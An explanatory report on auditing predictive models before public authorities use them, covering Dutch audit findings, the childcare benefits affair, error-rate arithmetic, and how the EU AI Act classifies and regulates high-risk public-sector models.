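# Auditing predictive models before public authorities use them: fairness, explanation and the EU AI Act

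## Predictive models in public decisions and what an audit before use is

A predictive model is a computer program that uses records of past cases to estimate something an authority does not yet know, such as whether a benefit application contains an error or how many people will be out of work next year. Tax offices, benefits agencies, police forces and migration services use such models to decide whom to investigate, whom to help first and which policy to adopt. A pre-deployment audit is a documented test of a model and its planned use, done before the model affects anyone. The auditor may work for the developer, the authority or neither.

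Much of the public evidence on how governments use these models comes from the Netherlands, where the national audit office has examined them repeatedly. For *Understanding algorithms* (2021), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked each ministry for its most important algorithms, meaning sets of rules that a computer follows to solve a problem or answer a question. About a quarter of the reported algorithms helped officials pick cases for further investigation. Almost no ministry had a complete list of its own algorithms. In *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Court counted 433 AI systems that 70 public organisations used or had used, of which 167 were still experimental.

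### Scores, rankings and forecasts

The most familiar kind of model gives each person or application a score. A benefits agency with thousands of applications cannot check every one by hand, so a model estimates the chance that each contains an irregularity, and officers check those above a cut-off. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs similarly sorts visa applications into likely successes and complex or risky cases, and an official then decides each one. The Netherlands Court of Audit saw several dangers in such models, including that the assumptions behind a risk profile may conflict with the law and that the model's recommendation may sway the official who is supposed to judge independently.

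A city that allocates social housing has a different problem, because the number of empty flats determines the cutoff. Suppose it has 100 flats and 3,000 households waiting, and a model ranks the households by their risk of becoming homeless within a year. The household in place 101 gets no flat, even if its score differs from the one above it only in the third decimal, and its place depends on who else applied. The city also cannot easily learn afterwards whether the families it housed needed the flats most, because a family that receives a flat will probably not become homeless. NL Times (2024) describes a related use at the Dutch benefits agency UWV, which predicts who will have no income when a benefit ends and offers support on that basis.

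Other models predict aggregate figures rather than outcomes for individuals. For example, a ministry may want to know how high unemployment will be in two years if parliament shortens the period for which people can draw benefits. An ordinary forecast extends past trends under the existing rules, and the ministry can check it after two years. The figure under the new rule is a what-if prediction, an estimate of what would happen under a different decision or policy, and past records may contain no example of that rule. If parliament adopts the rule, nobody can observe what unemployment would have been without it. An error in such a model can affect everyone the policy covers, but they receive no individual decision about the prediction that they could contest.

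### What an audit examines

The Netherlands Court of Audit found no comprehensive tool for auditing algorithms when it began its work, so it wrote one. The tool is a list of risks, each with a question for the auditor, covering governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT security and ethics. The Court meant the list for algorithms at any stage, but most of it applies before launch.

An auditor can sensibly start by asking what task the model supports, which statutory duty that task serves, and whether the owner, the developer and the officers who will use it all give the same answers. A model can fail this part of the audit even if it predicts well. In February 2020, for example, a Dutch court ruled that the legislation behind System Risk Indication (SyRI), a government fraud-detection system, unacceptably infringed citizens' privacy rights.

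The outcome that a model learns to predict is usually called the target. An agency may want to find irregular applications, but its records identify only those in which an officer looked for an irregularity and recorded one. If officers checked some people more closely than others, the records will show more irregularities among those people even if their applications contained no more. The Court warns that an algorithm will adopt the bias of officials who treated one population group differently in the past. A more technical fault is target leakage, where the input data already contain the outcome. For example, a fraud model that uses a field staff fill in only after they open an investigation would appear very accurate in testing but be useless on new applications.

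The remaining questions about data are more mundane and easy to neglect. Do the records represent the people to whom the authority will apply the model? Is all the personal data the model uses necessary? Did the developers keep the test data separate from the training data? Has the law changed since officials decided the old cases? A model that fits last year's income limits can be wrong this year even if its code has no errors.

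In one of three algorithms that the Court tested in depth, the agency had deliberately withheld explanations from its assessors. The system indicated that something was wrong with an application, and the assessor had to find out what. The agency wanted its staff to make their own checks instead of approving the system's result. That is a respectable motive, but an assessor who does not know why the system picked an application cannot notice when the reason was a bad one, and can explain little to the applicant.

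An audit should cover the human procedure around the model as thoroughly as the model itself. An auditor needs to know who sees the output, how much time they have, whether they can overrule it, and what happens to the applicant in the meantime. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited candidate selection at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, where analysts chose the search terms, ran them through a commercial platform and picked the shortlist from the results. Nobody documented the choice of terms or the reasons for picking a candidate, and a test of the platform alone would have missed both steps.

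### Counting the errors

Measuring a model's accuracy, and how it differs between groups, requires some arithmetic. Suppose a benefits agency receives 10,000 applications, of which 1,200 contain an irregularity. The model flags 1,200 applications for checking, of which 600 are irregular and 600 are in order. It misses the other 600 irregular applications and correctly leaves 8,200 unflagged.

| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
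|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all applications that are irregular | 1,200 ÷ 10,000 | 12% |
| Precision | Share of flagged applications that are irregular | 600 ÷ 1,200 | 50% |
| False negative rate | Share of irregular applications that the model misses | 600 ÷ 1,200 | 50% |
| False positive rate | Share of correct applications that the model wrongly flags | 600 ÷ 8,800 | 6.8% |

Precision is calculated over the people flagged, and the false negative rate over the people whose applications were irregular. These are different groups, although each happens to contain 1,200 people here. The comparison between precision and the false positive rate matters more. The 600 wrongly flagged people make up 6.8% of everyone whose application was in order, which looks like a small problem, but 50% of everyone flagged, which looks like a large one. Both figures are correct, so an authority that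 publishes only one of them is choosing how large the problem appears.

Overall accuracy, the share of all applications that the model sorts correctly, is nearly useless here. The model gets 8,800 of 10,000 right, or 88%, but a program that never flagged anyone would do equally well. Comparing the model with chance is more informative. A random draw of 1,200 applications would contain about 144 irregular ones, and the model finds roughly four times as many.

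The agency can also move the cut-off. If it flagged 2,400 applications and 900 of them were irregular, the false negative rate would fall to 25%, but the number of people wrongly flagged would rise from 600 to 1,500. Whether that is a good trade depends on what a flag leads to, such as a phone call or a stopped payment, which error rates don't measure.

In practice, the agency knows only what its officers found in the applications they opened. It does not know that there are 1,200 irregular applications, and it cannot estimate the 600 misses unless officers also check a random sample of the rest. Even when the totals are correct, a model can err far more often for one group than for another. The same terms apply to the housing list once the number of flats sets the cutoff. A forecast of unemployment needs other measures, such as how far earlier forecasts were from the actual figures.

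### Who tests, and when

The developer or the authority can do all of this itself. In-house staff have the code and the data, and can fix faults while they are still easy to fix. However, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) report in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders do not find internal audits credible, partly because organisations carry them out in different ways and rarely share the results. In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit was also concerned that public bodies have an incentive to classify their own systems as low risk. The bodies had published only 5% of their systems in the national Algorithm Register, and said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of them.

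An outside audit is a test by people who neither built the model nor plan to use it. *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), by the Netherlands Court of Audit, found basic failings in systems already in use. The police had not checked for bias in a system that forecast where and when incidents were likely. The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced its algorithm for judging passport photographs and could not verify for itself that the judgements were right. Nine algorithms are too few to give a failure rate for government as a whole.

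There are two reasons to test a model before launch rather than after. First, an office that has come to depend on a model cannot easily switch it off. The same audit found that after the Social Insurance Bank withdrew an algorithm for assessing applications for personal care budgets, staff had more to do by hand and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. Second, Verma and colleagues add that late audits let harm spread while repairs are delayed.

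Audits before use do not remove the need for monitoring after launch. Applicants change, laws change, and staff find their own ways of working with a system. In the Barcelona records, Galdón-Clavell found that the gap between men and women in shortlisting narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so a test in either year would have been a poor guide to the gap in the other. Galdón-Clavell argues for continuous measurement. The figures support that conclusion, though Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, an auditing firm with an interest in it.

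The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer, such as a city or a benefits agency, uses the system. A tax office that builds its own model is both. When the roles are separate, the deployer may know very little about the system. The vendor of the Barcelona platform, for example, did not disclose the platform's matching and ranking method to the agency or the auditors. The Act also sorts systems by risk, as Verma and colleagues outline. It prohibits some uses and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, including many that public authorities use for benefits, policing, migration and education. It requires transparency for certain other systems and has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those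 behind chatbots. Systems outside these categories face few duties.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

A Dutch childcare benefits case gave European politicians a concrete reason to demand checks on predictive models before use. The Netherlands pays parents part of their childcare costs in advance, based on their own estimate, and verifies the claim later. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional matters, describes the tax administration's interpretation of the law in its *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021). Under that interpretation, parents who could not prove the hours they had used, or their own contribution, had to repay the whole year's allowance, even if they had acted in good faith. Some families had to repay several years of allowances of about €30,000 a year, although the incorrect part was much smaller.

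In 2011 the Dutch tax administration introduced a computer system that learned from examples of correct and incorrect allowance applications to pick out suspect ones. Citizenship was among its many indicators, although entitlement to the allowance does not depend on nationality. In late 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the administration €2.75 million for discriminatory processing, Compliance Week reported. The administration had also kept data on dual nationality that it should have deleted in January 2014, and in May 2018 its system still contained such data on 1.4 million people. In April 2022 it received a record fine of €3.7 million over a separate blacklist of 270,000 people, according to the Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022).

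Auditors in 2011 could have caught the nationality indicator simply by asking about its legal basis. They would also have had reason to question the model's target. If the examples of incorrect applications came from officials' own verdicts, the model learned from a practice that treated minor discrepancies as fraud. The Venice Commission notes that between 2012 and 2019 officials designated some 25,000 to 35,000 people as guilty of malice or gross negligence, and that 94% of these designations were unjustified because there was no clear evidence, no proper record or no reason given to the parents.

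The model was only part of the problem, however. A special anti-fraud team, working from signals that staff passed on, investigated a childminding agency on the assumption that 80% of recipients were "bad". The administration needed no algorithm to unlawfully stop the allowance for whole groups of parents, and it eventually found no fraud. Parents could complain only through a call centre and struggled to get any explanation, and the highest administrative court upheld the full repayments until October 2019. An audit that measured only the model's error rates would have missed most of this, which is the best argument for including the law and the human procedure in the audit.

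The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The Venice Commission recommended that authorities preserve anonymised training data so that others can look for bias later, and that they retrain any system found to be biased. The EU institutions were already negotiating the AI Act when Politico published *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022).

Compensation is still incomplete, and the number of victims is disputed. Sources told the newspaper NRC that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). The ministry replied that nobody could draw a sound conclusion without reassessing every file. In September 2026 the responsible state secretary told parliament that one foundation handling claims for additional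 compensation would have to go from about 300 a month to at least 675 to meet the government's end-of-2027 target, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

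## Which public-policy models the AI Act classifies as high-risk

The AI Act would classify the Dutch tax administration's system for picking out suspect childcare claims as high-risk if an authority introduced it today. A forecast of how many families would lose money under a new childcare allowance would almost certainly not be high-risk, even if parliament relied on it. The Act's detailed duties, including checks before use, apply only to high-risk systems.

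Article 6 of the Act sets out two ways for a model to be classified as high-risk. The first covers products that already need outside safety approval, such as surgical robots. High-risk models that support public decisions nearly always fall under the second, Annex III, which lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment, public benefits, policing and migration. The list is exhaustive and names particular uses within each area, so a model used in policing or migration may still fall outside it.

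The most detailed guide to the list is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. Businesses could propose changes until 23 July, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). The software vendor Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026, but none had appeared by early December. The final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the national market surveillance authorities that enforce the Act will probably start from it. The duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in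 October 2026.

### From the software to the list

The provider must classify its own system before the system goes on the market or into service. It first checks whether the model is an AI system. The Act's definition requires a system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A program that only compares a household's income with a limit entered by officials does not infer, so the Act probably would not cover it, even if it wrongly turned many people away. The Dutch childcare system learned from examples, so the Act would cover it. The anti-fraud team's blanket suspicion of one agency's customers involved no AI, so the Act would not have applied to it.

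Classification also depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If a provider presents a scoring tool as suitable for almost any use, the European Commission counts high-risk uses as part of its intended purpose. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not change this if the sales material promotes those uses. An authority can also become the provider by changing the system's purpose. For example, a city that bought software to forecast demand for social housing and then used it to rank applicants would take on the provider's duties.

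In the European Commission's view, having an official make the final decision does not change a system's classification, because it does not change what the system is for. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so an authority cannot use that oversight as proof that its system is not high-risk. This is probably the most important point in the draft for public bodies, since nearly all the Dutch systems described earlier formally left the decision to an official. Outsourcing does not change the classification either, because Annex III also covers companies that act on an authority's behalf.

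The provider then compares the purpose with the list. The main entry for welfare is point 5(a), which covers systems that authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission includes unemployment, sickness and housing benefits, social housing, childcare, and employment and training services. It excludes tax remission because it does not consider this a benefit or service as such, even if it supports people financially. The high-risk duties would therefore protect a family that receives €1,000 in housing benefit but not one that receives the same sum in tax remission. This distinction follows the wording of the Act but is hard to justify by the effect on the family.

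Point 6 covers five uses in law enforcement, but the European Commission excludes the administrative work of tax and customs authorities from it. A model that picks income tax returns for a routine check therefore seems to fall outside both points. The exclusion ends where the work becomes a criminal investigation, and a country cannot avoid that limit just by calling an offence administrative, because the courts also look at the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty. A tax office could have high-risk duties for a model that it uses on allowance claims but not for a nearly identical model that it uses on tax returns.

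Point 7 covers migration, including systems that assess the risk a person poses on entry or help officials examine asylum, visa and residence applications. The Dutch foreign ministry's sorting of visa applications would very likely fall under this point.

The Act bans some uses rather than classifying them as high-risk. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, names nine prohibited practices, two of which concern the kind of scores that authorities use: social scoring, and predicting solely from profiling or personality traits that an individual will commit a crime. A reoffending score for someone the police have already detained can be lawful but high-risk, because verifiable facts already link that person to a crime.

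### The four exceptions, and why profiling removes them

A system whose use is on the list can still avoid being classified as high-risk under Article 6(3) if it performs one of four limited tasks. The examples in this table come from the European Commission.

| Exception | Can qualify | Does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Filing visa documents into fixed folders and marking exact duplicates | Labelling documents as more or less useful to the official |
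| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different result |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed eligibility checks for quality control | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
| Preparatory task | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending a result in the case |

A provider needs only one of the four exceptions. However, the European Commission reads them all narrowly, because they remove safeguards for fundamental rights, and adds that the system must not materially influence the decision. Osborne Clarke similarly warns that the exceptions could be narrower than many providers expect. For example, a chatbot that gives an official facts from an applicant's file, such as the applicant's age, is exempt as long as the official reviews them. A chatbot that answers legal questions about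 the same applicant's eligibility is high-risk, because the official's decision depends on its answers.

The draft treats summaries more leniently. It exempts a system that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits, provided that the official also reviews the relevant information in the reports. An official with a full caseload may read only the summary, and if it omits a diagnosis, that omission can determine the decision. The exemption therefore depends on how officials work, which the provider cannot control, so an auditor should check whether they open the reports.

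A provider that claims an exception must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The provider's judgement stands unless a market surveillance authority overrules it. These authorities can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the duties for high-risk systems. The Netherlands Court of Audit's concern about public bodies that rate their own systems applies fully to an authority that builds its own model.

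No exception applies to a system that profiles people. The Act uses the definition of profiling in EU data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, economic situation, reliability or likely behaviour. Predicting which people will commit fraud counts as profiling, but sorting them by age or sex does not necessarily count. The person profiled need not be the applicant. In an example from the European Commission, a system that looks for inconsistencies in past hiring decisions would normally qualify for an exception, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

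Profiling prevents a system whose use is already on the list from claiming an exception, but it does not make a system high-risk by itself. A city library that profiled its members to recommend books would have no high-risk duties, though data protection law would still apply. Models that score people for a use on the list can almost never claim an exception, because a prediction about a named person is nearly always profiling. In practice, the exceptions cover software that files, translates, transcribes or checks forms.

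### Individual and aggregate outputs

In policing and migration, the classification usually depends on whether the output concerns a particular person. The European Commission places forecasts of where and when crimes are likely outside the three parts of point 6 on assessing people: 6(a) on potential victims, 6(d) on potential offenders and 6(e) on profiling in criminal investigations. A terrorism threat level for a government district is also outside, since it applies to everyone there. The same goes for a model that predicts migration flows from aggregate data or how many staff a border post will need.

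Group statistics fall under the high-risk list once somebody applies them to an individual. Suppose a model finds that 8% of visitors who arrive by a certain route in summer overstay their visas. A ministry can use that figure for planning without any high-risk duties. But if border software assigns the 8% to a named traveller and sends them for extra checks, the figure becomes an individual risk flag under point 7(b).

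An authority cannot avoid the high-risk classification by dividing the work between two programs. In one of the European Commission's examples, an AI module calculates only group rates and an ordinary rules engine applies them to named travellers. Neither is high-risk alone, because the module produces no individual output and the rules engine is not AI. But linked components with a joint high-risk purpose count as one system, so the combination is high-risk. A component is exempt only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed outputs that materially influence an individual case.

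The data must also be aggregated enough that nobody can be identified from it. An overstay rate for a large country identifies nobody, but a rate for a village from which only one family applied reveals information about that family. The Commission warns that figures covering only a few people, or figures that someone can link to other data, may still be personal data.

Whether point 7(b) covers a model depends on how the authorities treat people as well as on the data. A model that flags an incoming flight as a health risk is covered if it selects particular passengers for testing because of their individual features, but not if the authorities test everyone on board.

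The distinction looks weakest in two examples about cars. Both systems use number plates and travel times to find unusually long journeys. The first sends the vehicle to a secondary lane for a technical inspection and is outside the high-risk list, even if guards also routinely check the passengers of flagged vehicles. The second issues an alert that a named traveller may be an irregular migrant and is high-risk. Travellers may have much the same experience at the border in both cases, but the systems differ in how the provider describes the output and whether the system links it to a name.

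### Five models, classified step by step

The benefits agency's fraud model from the earlier arithmetic is high-risk. It learned from past cases, so it is an AI system, and it selects benefit applications for investigation, a use the European Commission lists almost exactly under point 5(a). The Commission reasons that a flag can lead to scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal, even though a case handler decides whether the claim is fraudulent. The exemption for preparatory tasks does not apply, because the model evaluates individual cases and profiles applicants by predicting their reliability from personal data. The Act's exception for detecting financial fraud does not apply either, because it covers only point 5(b), on credit scoring.

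The city's model that ranks households for its few flats is high-risk, even though everyone on the waiting list already qualifies. The European Commission treats a system that shares out limited home-care hours among eligible people as high-risk, because priority determines who actually gets the service, and it also lists the ranking of social housing applicants by urgency. Predicting that a household will become homeless within a year evaluates its members' economic situation, so the profiling rule excludes any exception. A program that only forwarded each application to the right office would not be high-risk.

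**Job-seeker profiling.** A public employment service uses a model to estimate each person's chance of staying unemployed, then uses the estimate to decide who gets counselling or training. The better reading is that the model is high-risk, but this classification rests on analogy because the European Commission gives no such example under employment or benefits. The Commission counts employment and training services among the essential services in point 5(a), and a model that allocates scarce training places resembles the one that allocates home-care hours. The job-seeker model also profiles people. If the service also uses it to match people with vacancies, point 4(a), on recruitment, applies too. The Commission's examples under that point include an employment agency that ranks candidates for its caseworkers.

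The classification is less certain if the score only prompts an offer of help. The European Commission places a system that identifies people in need of preventive care outside point 5(a), as long as nobody uses its output to prioritise or exclude anyone. By the same reasoning, the model that the Dutch benefits agency UWV uses to offer support might fall outside, but only while everyone else can get the same support on the same terms. Once places run short, the output becomes a ranking, because the people the model picked are ahead of those it missed.

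A neighbourhood crime map that uses recorded burglaries to predict which streets will see more of them is not on the list of high-risk uses, even though it is an AI system used for law enforcement. The European Commission says predictive crime mapping falls outside point 6(e), even when it gives neighbourhoods a criminality score, so long as it does not profile individuals. Because the map has no listed use, the exceptions do not need to be considered. The software would become high-risk if it also listed residents likely to offend, and would be banned if it identified those residents by profiling alone.

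The classification is less clear when an officer stops someone because the map marks the street as dangerous. Profiling means automated processing of personal data, and the officer's inference is not automated, so the map is probably not high-risk. The person stopped has still been treated individually on the basis of a prediction about a group.

A ministry's simulation of shorter unemployment benefits may fail the first step of the test, which is whether it is an AI system. It probably isn't one if it only applies the old and new rules to a sample of households, but it probably is if it learned from data how people change their behaviour when benefits end.

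The simulation's purpose is harder to classify, but a benefit simulation is outside the list by analogy with examples from private finance, even if it uses personal data. The European Commission places simulations that test how customers would respond to new prices outside the credit-scoring point, and does the same for simulations that help insurers design life insurance products, because neither assesses an individual customer. The Commission also explains point 5(a) throughout in terms of decisions about individual people, and no household in the sample gains or loses anything because of its own result. The point could seem to apply if read literally, since the simulation may calculate each sampled household's eligibility, and a reform that shortens benefits does reduce them in the ordinary sense. If the benefits agency later used the household results to choose whose benefits to review,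 that new purpose would make the model high-risk.

| Model | Relevant point | Result | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit fraud score | 5(a) | High-risk | Selecting applications by a random draw |
| Housing ranking | 5(a) | High-risk | Only forwarding applications to the right office |
| Job-seeker profiling | 5(a), and 4(a) for job matching | High-risk, by analogy | Only inviting people to services open to all on equal terms |
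| Neighbourhood crime map | 6(a), 6(d), 6(e) | Not high-risk | Adding predictions about individuals |
| Benefit reform simulation | 5(a) | Not high-risk, by analogy | Using household results to select cases |

### The dispute over models that inform policy

Many of the models used to make public policy are therefore not subject to the Act's high-risk duties. An unemployment forecast, a migration forecast or a reform simulation can influence the law or the budget even if its provider does none of the testing that the Act requires for a fraud score. Other law still applies, including data protection law where the model uses personal data. The Act also allows an authority to audit such a model voluntarily.

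The European Commission defends a short list as proportionate. It wants the rules to target uses that pose significant risks and to avoid burdening most AI systems unnecessarily, even in the eight sensitive areas. This argument has merit. A ministry may run dozens of versions of a forecast in a month, and full compliance for each would mostly produce paperwork. A simulation also affects people only after ministers, parliament and often the press have had a chance to challenge its assumptions, whereas a fraud score can delay someone's rent money the same week. The person affected by an individual decision also faces the authority alone.

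One argument against the limit is that a model the Act leaves unchecked can affect more people than one it covers. Suppose the reform simulation underestimates by €15 a month what each of 200,000 households will lose. Together they would lose €36 million a year more than parliament expected. The fraud score in the earlier example wrongly flagged 600 people. A fraud investigation can harm a family far more than losing €15 a month, so the simulation's error is not necessarily worse, but the Act requires checks only on the fraud score. Parliamentary debate is also a weaker safeguard if members see only the headline figure and the ministry does not publish the model. The people affected cannot contest the simulation's prediction themselves.

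Annex III does not consistently follow the distinction between assessing people and assessing places. Under point 5(d), which covers the dispatch of emergency services, the European Commission classifies a system as high-risk if it predicts how a wildfire will spread and recommends where to send crews, even though it assesses places. A program that recommends where to send police patrols also assesses places, but it stays outside the list unless it dispatches them to emergencies. The difference in urgency only partly explains why the wildfire system needs a check in advance and the patrol program does not.

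The argument for the limit is reasonably strong for reform simulations, because the Act's requirements suit systems that produce outputs about individual cases, and a simulation needs different tests. The argument is much weaker for crime maps, which direct officers towards particular streets day after day, usually without a vote or a public debate. The residents of those streets may share an ethnic origin or a low income. The Act's high-risk duties would not apply today to a system like the Dutch police forecast, which the police had not checked for bias.

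The Commission must review the list every year and can add uses by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, if they meet the conditions in Article 7. Crime mapping would be an obvious candidate, since law enforcement is already one of the list's eight areas.

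## What the Act requires before a high-risk model is used, and who checks

A benefits agency that introduces a new fraud score on or after 2 December 2027 will need test results, descriptions of the data and instructions for use before it scores its first application. The provider must produce most of these documents, and the agency must add its own assessment of how the score could affect people's rights. An agency that built the score itself must do both. For nearly all the models discussed so far, nobody outside the provider and the agency has to approve the documents before launch.

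In July 2026 the European Union amended and postponed these duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the whole Act with the changes marked.

### What the provider must test and write down

**Risk management.** Article 9, in the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires the provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must also estimate the risks of foreseeable misuse, such as an officer stopping a payment because of a flag without checking the application. It must remove these risks through design where technically feasible, reduce the others, and give the deployer information and, where appropriate, training.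 The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who judges this or by what standard, so in practice the provider decides.

Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying technical information. In the Dutch childcare affair, the rule that parents had to repay a whole year's allowance made every wrong flag far more harmful. No software developer could have changed that rule, so a provider could probably leave it out of the risk file. An auditor who followed Article 9 alone would miss one of the main causes of the harm.

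The provider must test the system before launch against metrics and thresholds that it defined beforehand. An auditor should therefore ask for the document that set the thresholds and check that it predates the test results. The Act does not specify which metrics to use or what result is good enough. The fraud model from the earlier arithmetic wrongly flags 6.8% of correct applications, and about half of its flags are correct. It would pass if the provider had set a threshold of a false positive rate below 10%, but fail if the threshold were a precision of at least 60%. The Act allows either threshold, so a provider that has already run a pilot can choose the one it knows its model will meet.

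The Act does not specify a fairness measure. It does not state whether wrong flags must be equally common among men and women, whether a flag must be equally reliable for both, or how large a difference is allowed.

The Act's data rules, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*, cover, among other things, where the data came from, why any personal data were first collected, and how the developers labelled and cleaned the records. The provider must also state its assumptions about what the data measure. When reviewing those assumptions, an auditor should ask whether officers' past findings are a sound target for the model to predict.

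The provider must look for and take measures against biases that are likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. This happens with a fraud score if officers check only the flagged applications and the agency then retrains the model on what they found. Asking how many training cases came from random checks is a quick way to gauge how serious the problem is.

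The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The Act sets no minimum sample size. If the test data contain 80 correct applications from members of a small minority and the model wrongly flags six of them, the false positive rate is 7.5%, but two more wrong flags would raise it to 10%. The Act leaves the provider to decide whether 80 cases are enough to call the model safe for that minority.

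Article 42 presumes that providers took proper account of the setting where a system will be used if they trained and tested it on data from that setting. The Dutch childcare records would probably have met this test because they came from the right country and scheme, even if they contained officials' unjustified verdicts. The presumption does not cover the examination for bias.

Under Article 11, the provider must write the technical documentation before launch and keep it up to date. The contents, listed in Annex IV, include what the model is designed to optimise, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the test data, the metrics for potentially discriminatory impacts, and signed and dated test reports. The provider must also explain why its performance metrics suit the system. This is probably the most useful part of the file, because the provider has to justify in writing its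 choice between, for example, precision and the false positive rate. Smaller companies can use a simplified form.

Providers must keep this documentation available to national authorities for ten years, but they need not publish it or show it to the people affected. The system must also log events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months would be far too short for a benefits agency, because an agency without logs cannot reconstruct why its model flagged someone, and Dutch parents were still disputing childcare benefit decisions years later.

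**Instructions for use.** Article 13 requires the provider to tell the deployer the system's purpose, its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, and the circumstances that could make the system less accurate or create risks. The provider must report performance for particular groups only "when appropriate", and describe features that help explain an output only "where applicable". Both are among the things a public body most needs to know, so a careful buyer would require them in the contract. The system must also be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output, but this does not clearly oblige a vendor to reveal a ranking method like the one the Barcelona platform's vendor withheld.

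**Human oversight.** Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a computer's output without thinking. The deployer must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The Dutch agency that deliberately gave its assessors no explanation for a flag would have to show how they could still interpret the flag correctly.

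The Act sets no minimum time per case and requires no proof that officers catch the model's mistakes, though experiments have studied whether people do. It requires two people to confirm a match separately only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, and allows exceptions for police and border authorities. For a fraud score, an auditor could include some applications with known errors in a pilot and count how many the officers correct.

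Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. The provider must declare the level in the instructions. The system must also withstand errors, inconsistencies and attacks. An auditor can easily test some of this, for example by raising a household's income by one euro, or deleting a field that applicants often leave blank, and seeing whether the score jumps.

### Late standards and later dates

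Harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request, are technical documents meant to supply much of the missing detail. Providers do not have to follow them, but a system that conforms to a standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, provided the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to it. A provider that does not apply the standards fully must document how it will comply by other means.

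European Union lawmakers wrote in July 2026 that the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They set no deadline for standards on bias or data quality and said only that the Commission should have support measures in place "in due time". The standards organisations CEN and CENELEC have been working on separate documents on managing bias and on dataset quality.

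The Commission can adopt its own "common specifications", with a similar legal effect, if the standards miss their deadline or do too little for fundamental rights, and no suitable standard is due to be published soon in the Official Journal. Standards and common specifications could set out how providers should report error rates by group or handle small samples. But they could not be used to decide how many innocent people a benefits agency may investigate to find one more irregular claim, because that is a political choice that a technical committee is poorly placed to make.

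Because of the delays, lawmakers moved the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk products, such as surgical robots, have until 2 August 2028.

If a high-risk system is on the market or in service before the date set for its category, the duties generally apply only once its design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

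This transitional rule applies to a type and model of system rather than to each copy. If a vendor sells its first copy of a fraud score in November 2027 and a city buys an identical copy in 2029, neither copy has to meet the high-risk requirements until August 2030. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch before December 2027 and then leave the design unchanged, even where a change would correct a fault. The Digital Omnibus does not specify whether retraining a model on new cases counts as a significant change in design. A city that does not want to wait can make earlier compliance a condition of purchase.

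### How the provider assesses itself

Before launch, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements. For points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include education, employment, benefits, policing and migration, Article 43 prescribes "internal control". The provider assesses the system itself, without a notified body (an outside organisation that a member state has approved to assess systems under the Act).

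Under the procedure in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's rules, examines its own technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that the design process and the plan for monitoring after launch match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible, and adds the CE marking. On a fraud-scoring model, the marking means that the provider did these checks itself. Where the Act requires a notified body, that body's identification number follows the marking.

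Biometric systems, under point 1 of Annex III, are the exception. A provider that has fully applied the harmonised standards can choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body. If neither relevant standards nor common specifications exist, it must use a notified body. When the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

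Because the standards are late, a facial recognition system needs an outside assessment, while the provider of a benefits model still assesses itself, with less guidance on how to do it. It is hard to see why a benefits model should need less scrutiny because it deals with income instead of faces.

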